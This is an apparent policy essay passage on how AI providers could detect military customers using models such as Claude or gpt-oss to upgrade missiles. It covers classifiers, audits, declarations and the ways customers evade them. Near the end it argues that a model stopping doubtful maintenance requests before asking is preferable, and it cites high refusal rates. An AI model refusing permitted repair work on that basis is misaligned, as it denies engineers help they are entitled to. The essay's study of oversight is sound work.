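On classified networks, what a provider sees depends on how it supplies the model. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a platform that was run by the software company Palantir and could handle information up to the "secret" level. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, though it told an appeals court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Such tests let the Pentagon check how Claude answers without showing Anthropic what engineers later ask. If a contract on those terms banned modifying weapons, Anthropic would have to rely on the customer to obey the ban or admit breaking it.

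OpenAI says it has kept more control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it wrote that it supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers, and keeps employees with security clearances involved. It claims this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its three limits. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

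No outsider has confirmed how well this works. Even if it works as described, OpenAI uses it to check for forbidden uses, such as directing autonomous weapons, and a classifier built for that would not be designed to detect an increase in a missile's range from one software release to the next. The cleared employees could be more useful, because they might be allowed to read a classified baseline.

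A company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot see the requests customers make when they run it on their own computers. EdgeRunner built one of its military models on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for download. The military version refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions, almost as many as the original's 97.0 per cent, so OpenAI's training still had an effect after EdgeRunner adapted the model. But this training is not a reliable safeguard, because anyone with a copy of the model can keep changing it. Another EdgeRunner model, built on one from the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8 per cent.

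Closing an account also has limited effect on people with other tools. The Chinese researcher ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the group in Yemen had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages. A manufacturer can do the same for ordinary commercial reasons, and each provider would then see only part of the upgrade.

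### What would help, and who would object?

Five remedies could give a provider some of the missing information. The last column of the table is an inference from each group's interests.

| Remedy | What it needs | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Customer declaration | A signed statement of the weapon, its baseline and the purpose of the work | Few customers, because it costs little |
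| Verified access | Proof of who the customer is and which government it works for | Small suppliers with little paperwork to show |
| Shared change records | The approved baseline and a description of each change | Manufacturers with trade secrets, and governments with classified data |
| Audits | An inspector with a security clearance and access to test results | Manufacturers and defence ministries |
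| Terms for subcontractors | The same clause in every contract down the supply chain | Suppliers that do civilian and military work in one office |

Declarations are easy to make, and people lie in them. One of the Chinese actors in Anthropic's cases posed as an American defence manufacturer, and the Russian buyer claimed that some sensors were for civilian biomedical work. Honest people can also be wrong about their own project. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Declarations are still useful, because a provider that discovers a false one can end the contract without arguing about what "development" means.

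Anthropic already verifies some customers. Its usage policy lists two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, in which approved customers can get adjusted safeguards. It lists none for defence engineering. A programme for weapons would also require a policy change, because the weapons section has no exception for approved work.

The case for verifying users is still strong, and Anthropic makes it for biology. It concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, so a classifier alone cannot allow the good work and stop the bad. It now believes it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, combined with some data retention. The same reasoning applies to flight code, but a customer's identity is less informative there. A customer who works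 in a vaccine laboratory is more likely to have a harmless purpose, whereas a verified missile manufacturer does both repairs and upgrades every week, so its identity doesn't show which one a request is for.

A provider could answer the question directly from change records, which manufacturers already write to get changes approved. It might need only the missile's approved range and its expected range after the change, or a statement from the government official who checks how the contractor classified the change. For some missiles, even those figures are secret. Anthropic has employees with security clearances, according to a sworn company statement reported by AIChief, but they might not be allowed to share what they read with the colleagues who enforce the usage policy. The Pentagon plans a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, according to OpenAI, which would be a good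 place to agree on a form that reveals as little as possible.

Audits avoid some of the secrecy problem, because a cleared inspector could read the records and tell the provider only whether the manufacturer had kept to the terms. The inspector could check just a sample. If a manufacturer has labelled 200 jobs as maintenance and 10 of them are really upgrades, an inspector who examines 20 jobs at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 10, assuming the records show what work was really done. But the audit would come after the engineers had finished the work. The Pentagon, which accused Anthropic of seeking an "approval role" in its operations, would probably dislike even a check after the fact.

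Terms for subcontractors matter because the provider's direct customer may not be doing the engineering. The usage policy already covers people who reach Claude through resellers, but Anthropic may not know who they are. In one of its biology cases, it found that a single account belonged to an unauthorised reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Cumulative counting would be impossible without records of which model helped with which job. A missile's main contractor could require each supplier to keep such records, much as the Pentagon now requires of its software teams.

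### Which mistake is worse?

None of these remedies would remove all doubt, so a provider has to decide which mistakes it would rather make. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests about existing missiles, 900 for upkeep and 100 for a new capability. If its classifier stops 90 per cent of the requests for a new capability and 10 per cent of those for upkeep, it will block 90 of each. Half of the refusals will be mistakes, and 10 requests for a new capability will get through. These error rates are invented, and real ones would probably be higher, given how little the timer question reveals.

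Refusing to help with a safety repair can leave a missile's crew at risk. But the provider can reverse a refusal the same day if the customer explains the fault, and the manufacturer can usually do the repair without AI, though more slowly. Nobody can take back a guidance program once the missiles carry it. This favours stopping doubtful work before asking about it, as long as the provider replies quickly to an engineer who reports a dangerous fault.

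A provider that refuses too many requests also loses its ability to see the work. In another of the biology cases, a research platform sent the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. A missile manufacturer could lawfully switch to another company, or to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

That is a reason to ask about a doubtful repair before refusing it, but it doesn't justify helping with everything, because any company could excuse any job by saying a rival would have done it. The excuse is weakest for software that chooses its own targets, because a provider that sees enough of the code can tell what it does without knowing anything about the older missile.
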